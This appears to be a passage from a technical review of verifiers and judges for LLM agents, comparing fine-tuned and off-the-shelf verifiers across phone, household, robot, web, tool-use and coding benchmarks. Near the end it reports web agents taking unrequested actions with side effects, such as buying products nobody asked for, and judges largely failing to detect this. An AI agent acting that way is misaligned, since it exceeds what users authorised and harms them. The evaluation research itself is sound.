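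Top-1 selection accuracy is the share of steps at which the highest-scoring candidate is right. It is the closest measure to what the agent does, but it depends on the quality of the candidates as well as the verifier's skill. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo had almost the same pairwise accuracy on two sets of database questions, 76.5% and 76.2%. Its top choice was right 63.0% of the time on the first set but only 20.3% on the second, where the candidates seldom included a correct program. Reports of top-1 accuracy should therefore also give coverage, the share of steps at which at least one candidate is right.

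A verifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the actions are right, so about 80% of the actions it scores 0.8 should be right. A verifier that gives every candidate 0.4 is perfectly calibrated if 40% of them are right, but it can't rank them. When Landesberg recalibrated several judges without changing the order of their scores, the scores correlated better with the labels, but the choices hardly changed. Calibration matters when the agent uses a score to decide whether to act or ask for help. In that case, calibration should be checked only on the chosen actions, as *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* does, because picking the highest score favours overrated candidates.

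Task success is the share of whole runs that achieve the goal. Users care about it most, but it doesn't show whether a failure came from the policy, the verifier or something else, such as the text V-Droid fills in after choosing an action. Detecting a small improvement also takes many runs.

### Two studies that looked for a threshold

Two 2024 studies tried to establish how accurate a verifier must be. Both used models that are now old, and both judged complete programs.

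Chen and colleagues had a 13-billion-parameter model write programs for database questions and school math problems. They simulated verifiers of different accuracy by randomly inverting some of the programs' true scores. On the database questions, the verifier had to be about 80% accurate before choosing among sampled programs beat greedy generation, in which the model writes one program by always taking its most likely next word. Tree search, which scores partial programs and extends the best ones, needed a verifier that was about 90% accurate to beat picking the best of five complete programs, and was 10 to 20 times slower.

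The verifier had to be this accurate because greedy generation is a strong baseline. A policy that samples the right action 60% of the time and spreads the rest over many different mistakes will probably be right every time if it always takes its most likely action. An agent that samples and verifies gives up that advantage, so its verifier must be accurate enough to make up for the loss.

Real verifiers mostly fell short of the required accuracy. On one of the database sets, greedy generation was right 62.3% of the time, and using GPT-3.5-Turbo as the verifier to choose among candidates lowered this to 58.3%. When Chen and colleagues ran each program and included the result in the prompt, the verifier's pairwise accuracy rose from 67% to 90%, and the agent was right 67.0% of the time. Agents can rarely do this in full, because they would have to perform an action to see its result.

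The 80% figure shouldn't be applied to other agents, because it depends on the baseline and the number of candidates. It also comes from a simulation in which the verifier's errors were random, whereas a real verifier errs more often on wrong actions that look plausible.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by generating programs until one passed a set of tests. They used the short test sets that come with two programming benchmarks as verifiers, then checked with much longer sets whether the passing programs were correct. Among programs that passed the short tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models couldn't match one attempt by GPT-4o.

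Stroebl and colleagues also used a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted a fixed penalty for a wrong program that passed, and gave 0 for giving up. When the penalty was 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even though extra attempts were not penalized. The models solved easy problems early, so programs that passed on later attempts were mostly for hard problems and were more often wrong.

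The same reasoning applies to single actions. If a wrong action does c times as much harm as a right one does good, acting is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). For c = 4, that threshold is 80%. The verifier with f = 0.2 from the first table chooses correctly 75% of the time, so the agent should not rely on it alone. For a deletion or a payment, c may be far higher.

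Later work has qualified both studies. Dorner and colleagues show that false approvals don't always limit accuracy when the verifier gives graded scores. If some right answers score higher than any wrong answer, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows. Iyengar confirmed that short tests approve a larger share of a strong model's mistakes, from 1.5% for the weakest model to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that a weak model's passing programs are less trustworthy, because a weak model makes so many more mistakes. For example, if the tests pass every correct program, a model that is right 10% of the time and has 5% of its mistakes approved is right in 69% of its passes. A model that is right 90% of the time and has 30% of its mistakes approved is right in 97%.

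Iyengar also used a small labelled trial on the task at hand, rather than a universal threshold, to choose the number of samples, the models and the strictness of the verifier. The resulting choices came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost 2.5 points or more in at least one case.

### Testing a verifier on logged decisions

A builder can run such a trial on an agent's own logs before letting the verifier control anything.

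1. Draw a few hundred steps at random from real runs, and keep them apart from any data used to write the prompt or train the verifier. Save the history, the screen and all the candidates for each step.
2. Have people label every candidate as right or wrong without seeing its score. Allow several right answers per step, and mark the actions that can't be undone.
3. Score the candidates with the exact prompt, number of candidates and tie-breaking rule that the agent will use.
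4. Compare the top-scoring candidate with three baselines: the policy's first choice, a random candidate, and a majority vote, meaning the action the policy sampled most often once equivalent actions are grouped. Record coverage as the upper limit. If the agent lists its actions, sample the policy separately to get the first choice and the vote.
5. Count the steps where the verifier corrects a wrong first choice and those where it replaces a right one. Report ties and false approvals of irreversible actions separately.

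Suppose that on 400 steps a random candidate is right 44% of the time, the first choice 61%, the majority vote 63% and the verifier's choice 65%, with coverage at 82%. The verifier captures (65 − 44) / (82 − 44) = 55% of the possible improvement over a random choice, but it is only two percentage points more accurate than the majority vote, which needs no verifier.

The gain of four points over the first choice might come from 38 corrections and 22 new mistakes. If the verifier were no better than the policy, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20, so the builder should label more steps before relying on it. If the verifier passes, the builder should then run the agent on complete tasks with and without it, because logged steps can't show how the agent copes with the new situations its choices create. The builder should also repeat the test whenever the policy changes,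 since a new policy makes different mistakes and the false-yes rate may change.

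## Off-the-shelf and fine-tuned verifiers on the same tasks

Several groups have tested different verifiers on the same tasks and measured how each affected the results of complete runs. In phone and household tasks, small general models were poor verifiers until researchers trained them to verify. In some robot, tool-use and coding tasks, general models helped without this training.

### Phone tasks

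Dai and colleagues trained V-Droid's verifier from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. To measure what the training added, they ran the agent with the untrained Llama as the verifier and with GPT-4, using the model's output for "yes" as the score. They compared these versions with two designs that have no verifier: a generator, which writes its next action directly, and a selector, which reads a list of possible actions and chooses one by number. The table shows how many of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks each version completed.

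| Design | Model | Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0% |
| Verifier | GPT-4 | none | 34.5% |
| Generator | GPT-4 | none | 29.6% |
| Generator | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,100 steps | 27.4% |
| Selector | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,100 steps | 35.8% |
| Verifier | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,100 steps | 47.4% |

The untrained Llama's scores may have contained some information despite the 0% success rate. V-Droid takes about ten steps per task. If any mistake made the task fail, a verifier that chose correctly at half of all steps would complete a ten-step task only about once in a thousand attempts. By the same rough calculation, GPT-4's 34.5% corresponds to choosing correctly at about 90% of steps, and the trained Llama's 47.4% to about 93%.

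GPT-4 completed more tasks as a verifier than as a generator, which Dai and colleagues take as evidence that judging an action is easier than generating one. This evidence is weak because the difference is about six tasks out of 116, and an agent's results can vary by that much from one run to the next. The generator also follows the design of an earlier phone agent, T3A, so the two agents may differ in more than GPT-4's role. Such differences can matter, since rewriting the action history alone changed V-Droid's success rate by up to 19.5 points.

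Among the three trained Llamas, the verifier scored 11.6 points higher than the selector and 20 points higher than the generator. All three learned from the same labelled steps, but the verifier's training pairs the right action at each step with every wrong one, so a step with 50 possible actions yields 49 pairs for the verifier and one example for the selector. The result therefore combines the effect of scoring actions separately with the effect of having more training examples, and it doesn't prove that the verifier would beat a selector with equally rich training. This may not matter to a builder, since people's time for labelling is usually the scarce resource.

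The trained verifier wasn't better than GPT-4 from the start. Dai and colleagues trained it in four rounds with growing amounts of data:

| Training pairs | 9,000 | 27,000 | 55,000 | 110,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld tasks completed | 15.0% | 37.5% | 47.4% | 59.5% |

Each step gives about 50 pairs, so the first round used fewer than 200 labelled steps. The agent then completed less than half as many tasks as it did with off-the-shelf GPT-4. In the second round, it beat its GPT-4 result by three points. The full system completed 59.5% of tasks, but only 52.2% without a small set of examples that teach the agent to back out of a wrong screen.

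The 59.5% on AndroidWorld is an in-domain result, but Dai and colleagues also tested V-Droid on two benchmarks whose apps they had kept out of the training data. It completed 38.3% of AndroidLab's 138 tasks and 49% of MobileAgentBench's 100 tasks, beating the best earlier agents by 2.1 and 9 percentage points. The training carried over to new apps, since success on MobileAgentBench rose from 17% to 49% over the four rounds. But the comparison with off-the-shelf verifiers covers only AndroidWorld, so the fine-tuned verifier's advantage over GPT-4 might be smaller in apps it has never seen.

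Dai and colleagues reviewed failures by hand and found that many of V-Droid's still came from choosing the wrong action, even though the agent had an accurate history and a full description of the screen.

V-Droid's 59.5% was a record when it appeared, when people scored about 80%, but several agents had passed 90% by the end of 2025. Among the models that the benchmark tracker LLM Reference lists, the highest score is 85.1%, which H Company reported for its Holo4-27B in September 2026. These scores are for whole agents, so we can't tell from them how much a verifier contributes. The comparison by Dai and colleagues is still useful for that, but only for the models they tested.

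### Household tasks

Singhi and colleagues came closer to changing only the verifier. Their policy and both verifiers started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. They trained the policy on successful runs and one verifier on examples of right and wrong actions, and used the other verifier off the shelf. They repeated the experiment on EB-ALFRED with another small model, Gemma-3-4B. They also had the fine-tuned Qwen verifier choose actions for three much larger policies that had no training on these tasks.

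| Benchmark and policy | No verifier | Off-the-shelf verifier | Fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangR, trained Qwen 3B | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| EB-ALFRED, trained Qwen 3B | 44% | 44% | 49% |
| EB-ALFRED, trained Gemma 4B | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| EB-ALFRED, general Qwen 72B | 30% | not tested | 38% |
| EB-ALFRED, general Gemma 27B | 19% | not tested | 23% |
| EB-ALFRED, general InternVL 38B | 24% | not tested | 35% |

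The results with a verifier are averages over three runs, which mostly differed by one or two points. On LangR, which has 800 test instructions, the fine-tuned verifier's six points amount to about 48 more completed tasks. EB-ALFRED has only 300 instructions, so the gains there are about 15 tasks with Qwen and nine with Gemma. The Gemma result agrees with the others but would not be convincing alone. (The project page by Singhi and colleagues gives the Gemma policy's baseline as 38% and the gain as 13 points. That appears to be a copying error, because its category scores match the row for the 72B policy with a verifier in the paper.)

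The off-the-shelf verifier left the robot's average success rates almost unchanged, but a builder who looked only at the averages would miss larger changes on some kinds of task. On LangR instructions that describe an object instead of naming it, such as "a yellow curved fruit" for a banana, success fell from 59% to 48%. On tasks that involve every object of a given kind, success rose from 25% to 30%.

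The experiment also doesn't show whether the off-the-shelf verifier chose better than chance, because it didn't test a robot that chose at random among the same 16 sampled actions. Without a verifier, the robot always took the policy's most likely action, which is often better than a random sample. A verifier that only matched the policy may therefore have been making up for worse candidates. Either way, the result is a reason not to add the verifier, since 96 model calls per step did no better than one.

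After fine-tuning, the verifier no longer lowered any LangR category below the policy's own score. Tasks with three objects to rearrange had the largest absolute gain, from 64% to 82%. Singhi and colleagues highlight a 36% relative improvement on tasks with every object of a kind, but this was a rise from 25% to 34%, so the robot still failed about two-thirds of the time.

On EB-ALFRED, success fell in some categories even with the fine-tuned verifier. On instructions that identify objects by colour or shape, the Qwen agent fell from 48% to 41% and the Gemma agent from 56% to 53%. The Gemma agent also fell from 28% to 25% on tasks with more than 15 steps. Each category has only 50 instructions, so a three-point drop is one or two tasks and could easily be chance. The seven-point drop is three or four tasks, and it recurred with little variation over three runs. Yet the same verifier raised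 the 72B policy from 32% to 47% on the colour and shape instructions. Evidently it judged colours and shapes well enough to help a policy that often got them wrong, but not one that was already better at them.

A 3B verifier improved a 72B policy, which is encouraging for anyone using a model they can't train. But the verifier had learned from EB-ALFRED's training tasks and the policy hadn't, so the comparison is between task-specific training and general ability. The trained 3B policy completed 44% of the tasks by itself, more than the 72B policy did with the verifier's help. A builder who has the data and can train the policy should probably try that first.

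Drawing more candidates might have helped even without a verifier, so Singhi and colleagues also compared their method with a majority vote that used the same number of model calls. With 16 candidates and five verdicts on each, the verifier system makes 16 × (5 + 1) = 96 calls, so the majority vote got 96 sampled actions. Voting improved with more samples, but the fine-tuned verifier improved faster. The paper reports this comparison on EB-ALFRED, while the project page gives values that fit LangR, with the verifier rising from about 65% to 72% and the vote staying near 65%. The verifier gains more in both sources, but the size of its advantage on each benchmark is uncertain.

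### Robot arms

The candidates in VeGAS are short phrases, such as "pick up the apple", and the simulator carries out the movement. Robot arms need motor commands instead. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs these commands directly, usually a short sequence at a time.

Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, kept such a policy fixed and had it propose two movements at every decision. A verifier chose one, and the robot carried out the first eight commands of that movement. For each task, they trained a network with less than a million parameters to predict from the policy's own image features whether the task would succeed. It learned from 100 of the policy's runs on that task, labelled only as successes or failures. They compared it with GPT-5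 and GPT-6 Astra, which they used without further training. The table gives results for four tasks in LIBERO, a simulated environment, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it.

| How the robot chose | Average success | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Only one movement proposed | 78.8% | 0.68 s |
| At random between two | 77.5% | 0.69 s |
| Trained network, current situation only | 80.3% | 0.72 s |
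| Trained network, with recent history | 82.3% | 0.72 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, untrained | no higher than 82.3% | 7.4 s |
| GPT-5, untrained | no higher than 82.3% | 27.7 s |

The random choice is a useful control that the household experiments lacked. Picking at random between two independent proposals gives the same distribution of movements as taking one, so the 1.3-point difference between the two rows, over 600 episodes each, should be due to chance. Compared with that difference, the trained network's gain of 3.5 points is plausible but not large, and another set of episodes could shrink it considerably.

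The evidence was stronger on a real robot arm. Over three tasks with 50 trials each, average success rose from 44.7% to 67.3%. The gain was clearest for placing a soft toy on a plate, which rose from 64% to 94%. The rise from 38% to 52% for taking a cube out of a drawer could have been due to chance. Hsieh and colleagues did not test the large models on the real arm. Their slowness alone would have been a problem, because the arm runs eight commands in about half a second, at 15 per second, and GPT-6 Astra needed more than seven seconds to choose the next ones.

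This is the only experiment here that used a nearly current frontier model as the untrained verifier, and the model gave no advantage over a tiny trained network. But the test was hard for a language model, which had to work out where the gripper would end up from lists of numbers for the arm's motion and gripper. The large models also weren't given past wrist-camera images or the gripper's past orientation, which could have been included. GPT-5 completed only 60 episodes, so a difference of ten points could be due to chance. The large models could still have chosen better than chance while scoring no higher than the trained network.

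An off-the-shelf model helped when it was used to draw a path for the robot instead of judging each candidate action. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026), a system called VERITAS shows a general vision-language model the scene once, at the start of the task, and has it mark a path for the gripper on the image. At each decision, the policy proposes several movements. The system projects each one onto the image, measures its distance from the path and performs the closest. Checking takes less than a millisecond because the vision-language model runs only before the robot moves.

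The table shows success on real robots, with 50 trials per task. It also includes V-GPS, a method that scores movements with a value function. Zhang and Shah trained the one used here on a large set of robot recordings.

| Task | Policy alone | With V-GPS (trained) | With VERITAS (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot onto plate | 34% | 44% | 58% |
| Tape into box | 42% | 48% | 58% |
| Mouse into bowl | 36% | 46% | 56% |
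| Marker into mug | 34% | 48% | 60% |

Averaged over the four tasks, success rose 21.5 points, from 36.5% to 58%. (The paper gives the average real-world gain as 35%, which doesn't match these rates.) An untrained verifier therefore helped, and by more than a trained one. In simulation, Zhang and Shah also tried a version that updates the path as objects move, and a rule-based one that checks whether the robot goes through stages such as approaching, gripping and releasing in a sensible order. On average, both also did better than V-GPS.

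In VERITAS, the model generates a plan, and a simple geometric check evaluates the candidate actions. Because the model never judges the actions itself, VERITAS is not evidence that a general model's approval is reliable. Its design reverses the usual argument for verifiers, that models judge better than they generate. The method suits tasks where a drawn path captures most of what makes a movement good. Zhang and Shah expect it to struggle when the scene changes quickly, because the path stays fixed. A path on an image also can't show whether the gripper closes too early.

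### Web, tool-use and coding agents

Off-the-shelf scoring has also worked for agents that act through text. Kwok and colleagues scored single steps with their method, which averages over finely graded scores instead of asking for a yes or no. On TauBench, where an agent uses tools to serve simulated customers, success rose from 48.7% with one candidate per step to 54.0% with three and 55.7% with nine, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of that gain came from going from one candidate to three. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, success rose from 49.8% with one candidate to 51.4% with three and 54.3% with nine, using Gemini 3 Flash.

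These gains of 7 and 4.5 points are about as large as those from fine-tuned verifiers in household tasks, but they were not compared with a majority vote over the same candidates. In the web tests by Lee and colleagues, a general model that chose at every step barely beat such a vote. Some of the improvement on TauBench might likewise come from having several candidates rather than from the quality of the scores.

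Trained verifiers for web agents have brought gains of a similar size. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) trains a model to judge a web agent's steps and give written feedback, which the agent uses to revise its action. This feedback raised the success rate from 23.6% to 26.7% with a three-billion-parameter verifier and to 27.9% with an eight-billion-parameter one. The larger verifier led to more success than the smaller one on tasks in a Reddit-like forum (33.3% compared with 19.0%), but less on map tasks (16.1% compared with 22.6%). These results compare a trained verifier with none, so they don't show whether prompting a general model would have worked as well.

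*Agent0-VL* (2025) compares a fine-tuned verifier with an off-the-shelf one, but on finished solutions to visual reasoning problems rather than on an agent's next action. The fine-tuned verifier chose better among eight solutions than the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B did, across solution-generating models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. This agrees with the household results, where the off-the-shelf verifier was also a small model.

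### Whether the failures apply to current models

The off-the-shelf verifiers that clearly failed to help were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma-3-4B, all small models from 2024 or 2025. Their failures refute the idea that any general model can score actions because judging is easier than generating, but we can't predict from them how a much stronger model would do.

V-Droid gives direct evidence that the choice of model matters. With no fine-tuning, replacing Llama with GPT-4 raised the success rate from 0% to 34.5%. Fine-tuning Llama on 1,100 steps gave a success rate only 12.9 points higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might close the remaining gap, although its scores would still have to separate the right action from about 50 others.

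The verifier's general strength can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra did no better than a network with fewer than a million parameters when the candidates were motor commands. The policy's own training may matter as much. In VeGAS and in the robot study by Hsieh and colleagues, the policy had trained on the tasks or close relatives of them and the untrained verifier had not, so the verifier had to correct a policy with far more relevant experience. On TauBench and Terminal-Bench, a general model could improve an agent's choices. An explanation based on the policy's training would fit these results, but it remains a guess. Singhi and colleagues could have tested it by pairing an off-the-shelf verifier with their untrained 72B policy, but their experiments don't include that combination.

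In the terminal tests by Kang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol helped a small policy by choosing among its commands. A builder with access to such a strong general model could also let it write the commands itself. Using it only as a verifier makes sense if that is cheaper or more successful than using it as the policy, and a gain over the small policy alone doesn't show that it is either.

The most informative missing experiment would use a strong model as the untrained verifier in VeGAS. Singhi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to write the verdicts and explanations that trained the fine-tuned verifier, but never to choose the robot's actions. If o3 did as well as the 3B verifier, fine-tuning would mainly be a way to get the same judgments more cheaply. Their test with a weaker teacher gives some indication of how much the source of the judgments matters. A verifier trained on judgments from the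 eight-billion-parameter Qwen-3-VL instead of o3 reached 69% on LangR, two points lower than with o3 and four higher than the policy alone.

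## What tests against labelled decisions have found

Several benchmarks measure a verifier's errors directly, by comparing its verdicts with labels from people or other models. Some show the verifier candidate actions whose results are still unknown, as they are when an agent is choosing what to do. Others show it a finished run, including everything that happened after each action.

### Actions whose results are unknown

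*Web-Shepherd* introduced WebRewardBench, which tests a choice close to the one a web agent faces. Each item contains a task, a web page and five possible actions, one that a person chose and four that were rejected. The model scores all five without seeing the result of any of them. The benchmark has 707 items from Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on real websites, and 69 from WebArena, a set of simulated websites.

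The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank. An item counts 1 if the model ranks the person's action first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Ranking five actions at random gives an average of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 = 0.457. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from 2024, scored between 0.454 and 0.476 on the Mind2Web items from text alone, about the same as random ranking. On WebArena it scored 0.344. GPT-4o scored 0.56 to 0.60, and 0.67 to 0.70 with a checklist of the task's subgoals in the prompt. The fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter verifier, also with a checklist, scored 0.88 to 0.98.

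A stricter measure is the share of tasks in which the person's action ranks first at every step. On WebArena, GPT-4o with a checklist achieved this in 15% of tasks and the fine-tuned verifier in 85%. All the WebArena figures are multiples of 5%, so the test probably had only 20 tasks, which would make the counts 3 and 17. That gap is too wide to be chance, but a gap of five or ten points would be only one or two tasks, which is very weak evidence of a difference.

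An action labelled as rejected isn't always wrong. In the similar data that trained the verifier, one person typed a product name into a search box where a model had proposed clicking the box first. Filtering rules removed many such cases but probably not all. A general model is therefore sometimes marked wrong for preferring a reasonable alternative, while the fine-tuned verifier may have learned which of two good actions the human demonstrators tended to take.

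*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a comparable test for agents that call software tools. Each of its 984 items contains the user's instruction, the history, descriptions of the tools and two possible next actions, and the model has to pick the right one. Random guessing would score 50%. In one item, the user wants some files copied into a backup folder. The wrong action tries to copy them using their full paths, which matches the request but fails because this copy command only works within the current folder. The right action changes folders first.

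The items come from four older tool-use benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on each, in percent, for seven of the 17 models.

| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned verifier (4B) | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
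| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.3 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3-3B | 40.7 | 41.9 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 43.4 |

The fine-tuned verifier has the highest average only because of its BFCL score. Across the other three columns it averages 76%, compared with 84–85% for the three commercial models. It was trained on other items from BFCL and ToolSandbox, so its lead on BFCL may come partly from training on items made the same way.

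Ten of the 11 open models averaged below 55%, little better than guessing. Seven of the 11 were general models, and four were reward models trained for mathematics or web pages. One of these models was the eight-billion-parameter web verifier that did so well at ranking web actions on WebRewardBench, but it averaged 49.2% on tool calls.

The labels should be treated with some caution. Li and colleagues took the right actions from reference solutions or, for some failed runs, had a language model find the first mistake and write a correction. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then voted on whether the supposedly right action was better. The researchers kept items with three yes votes, dropped those with three no votes, and had people check some of the rest. In a sample of 100 items, people agreed with the outcome 96% of the time.

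Two of the three voters, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also in the table. The vote removed items whose labels both had rejected, which probably raised their scores relative to models that had no vote. It is therefore odd that both scored below chance on the BFCL items, which they had helped to screen. Many of those items may have been disputed, or the models may have answered differently when the question was put in another form. Either way, the BFCL column is weak evidence that GPT-5 can't judge tool calls.

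### Steps within a finished run

AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, tests how well a judge labels each step of a completed run as right, neutral or wrong. When labelling a step, the judge can read what the tool returned and what the agent did next. The benchmark has 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps, in which five models answered questions, researched on the web, called tools or served simulated customers. After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

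Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could consult official solutions and labels suggested by three language models. The suggestions might have swayed them, but the final labels matched each model's suggestions only 67–72% of the time, and a separate group that labelled 100 runs without suggestions agreed with the final labels on 84% of steps. Two of the suggesting models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were later among the 20 tested, but neither ranked first.

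Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning had the highest accuracy, 81.6%. The best open model, a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, reached 68.5%, and the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, reached 35.3%, about what random guessing among three labels would give. A judge that labelled every step correct would do better than guessing, scoring about 63%, because about that share of the steps are correct, going by the benchmark's published averages. Most of the open models scored lower than that, while Gemini 3 Flash made about half as many mistakes as such a judge would.

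Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of Gemini 3 Flash and the best open model. Both labelled too many steps as right. The open model did this more, which was the main reason for its lower accuracy. Both models had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they usually mistook for right ones, even though they could look ahead. Fan and colleagues suggest that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent does or doesn't use a document it has retrieved.

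Missing a wrong step is usually more serious than labelling a neutral step as right. The judges were worse at finding the first error in a run than at labelling steps overall. The best model found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs.

Small models also lost much more accuracy on difficult tasks. Qwen3-4B fell from 58.6% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, to 35.8% on GAIA, which involves longer web research. Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning fell only from 76.7% to 73.8%. A builder who tests a small verifier on easy tasks is therefore likely to overestimate its accuracy on harder ones.

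### Whole runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges with six experts, who decided whether each of 1,302 runs by four web agents had succeeded. Most of the judges received the agent's actions and reasoning along with the final page, either as text or as a screenshot. The main measure was precision, the share of approved runs that had succeeded. The best judge, GPT-4o with the page as text, had a precision of 69.8% and approved 83.1% of the successful runs. The weakest had a precision of 52.5%.

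A precision of 70% means that 30% of the runs the judge approved had failed, which is different from approving 30% of all failed runs. Precision depends partly on how many runs succeed, just as the chance of choosing a right action depends on the quality of the candidates. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) examined a subset of these runs, of which 32% succeeded. At that success rate, GPT-4o's figures imply that it approved about 17% of failed runs. If the agent had succeeded 80% of the time and GPT-4o's error rates had stayed the same, precision would have been about 95%. The poor result is therefore partly due to the agents' low success rate, although a better agent's failures might also be harder to spot.

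Later judges improved on these figures. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), WebJudge, which works from screenshots and the list of actions, reached 73.7% precision with GPT-4o and 82.0% with the newer o4-mini. In November 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev* reported AUROCs of about 0.92 and 0.93 for GPT-5.6 and one of Anthropic's Opus models on 292 of the runs, so a successful run usually got a higher score than a failed one. A specialised decision model did equally well, at 0.921, but its yes-or-no verdicts had 77.4% precision and missed 29% of the successes. These judges had no screenshots and only the first 12,000 characters of each page's text, so some of their errors may come from missing evidence.

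The experts had also marked runs in which the agent did something unnecessary that could have unintended effects, such as buying products nobody asked for. All the judges were poor at detecting this. The general models had an F1 (a kind of average of precision and the share of cases found) of 27–34%, compared with 84–90% for detecting that an agent was stuck in a loop. Only 19 of the 292 runs had side effects, so the 27–34% range is imprecise, but Lù and colleagues also found poor performance in the original tests. When GPT-4o-mini reported side effects, it was right about 7% of the time. A judge that can tell whether a task was completed may still be a poor safeguard against harm along the way.

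Current models do much better on narrower questions. In RuVerBench, by Peng and colleagues, the judge checks a research report or the full record of a coding run against one specific criterion, such as whether the agent avoided revealing its hidden instructions. Two groups of people independently labelled all 2,458 cases and agreed on 90.4% of them. Peng and colleagues settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence.

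| Judge (balanced accuracy, %) | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| People, against the final labels | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best of the 18 models were about as accurate as the people. Peng and colleagues had removed the ambiguous criteria, so those that remained were unusually clear. Real instructions to an agent will often be vaguer. Nearly every model did worse on the coding runs than on the reports, probably because the coding runs average 49,000 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) and the reports average 7,000.

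Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model here, also completed no tasks when V-Droid used it as a verifier without training. Qwen3.5-9B is about the same size but was far more accurate, so a small model from 2026 might also score phone actions better than Llama did. Qwen still scored 13 to 18 points below the leading models on coding runs, which resemble an agent's history more than a report does.

The three leading models mostly made different mistakes. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding runs. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding runs and tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked a missing step. This suggests a second model could catch some of the first one's errors. In Iyengar's mathematics data, by contrast, most models approved many of the same wrong answers. The three models' errors are probably still not independent.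 If overlap means the errors two models share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, independent errors at these accuracies would overlap by only about 4% on reports and 7% on coding runs.

A judge that relies on screenshots cannot see some mistakes. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared people's verdicts on 120 runs by agents using desktop software with those of a language model and of programs written to check each task. The language model chose the steps most likely to contain evidence, looked at their screenshots and could request more. It agreed with people on 95 runs, while the programs agreed with them on 113. The gap was narrower for individual requirements within a task, at 92.2% agreement for the language model and 97.3% for the programs, but one misjudged requirement can change the verdict on a whole run.

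The programs did better because they read the software's actual state. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the mistake is barely visible in a screenshot but clear in the file. The comparison somewhat favours programs, because Wei and colleagues left out tasks that a program couldn't fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes.

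Programs can also be too rigid. In AgentRewardBench, the web benchmarks' official rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful. One rule rejected "The closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park" because it required the park's name alone. Programs are better judges than language models when they check the state that the user cares about, but worse when they check for particular wording.

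### From finished runs to the next action

A judge can correctly decide whether a run succeeded and still misjudge its steps, because successful runs contain mistakes and failed runs contain many good actions. In AgentProcessBench, 4–14% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the type of task. In failed runs on BFCL, 64% of the steps were right. Judging a run may require only its final page, but choosing an action requires predicting which one will lead to a successful result.

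*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both skills on the same runs. People gave a verdict on each of 278 desktop, web and phone runs and labelled all 5,634 steps as right or wrong. About 500 steps were wrong. The table shows four of the judges, all of which could use the whole run to label its steps.

| Judge | F1 for whole runs | Share of wrong steps found | F1 for wrong steps |
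|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9% | 43.0% | 45.7% |
| SeekJudge with a fine-tuned 9B model | 74.2% | 33.1% | 38.0% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 30.6% | 37.9% |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 12.6% | 21.2% |

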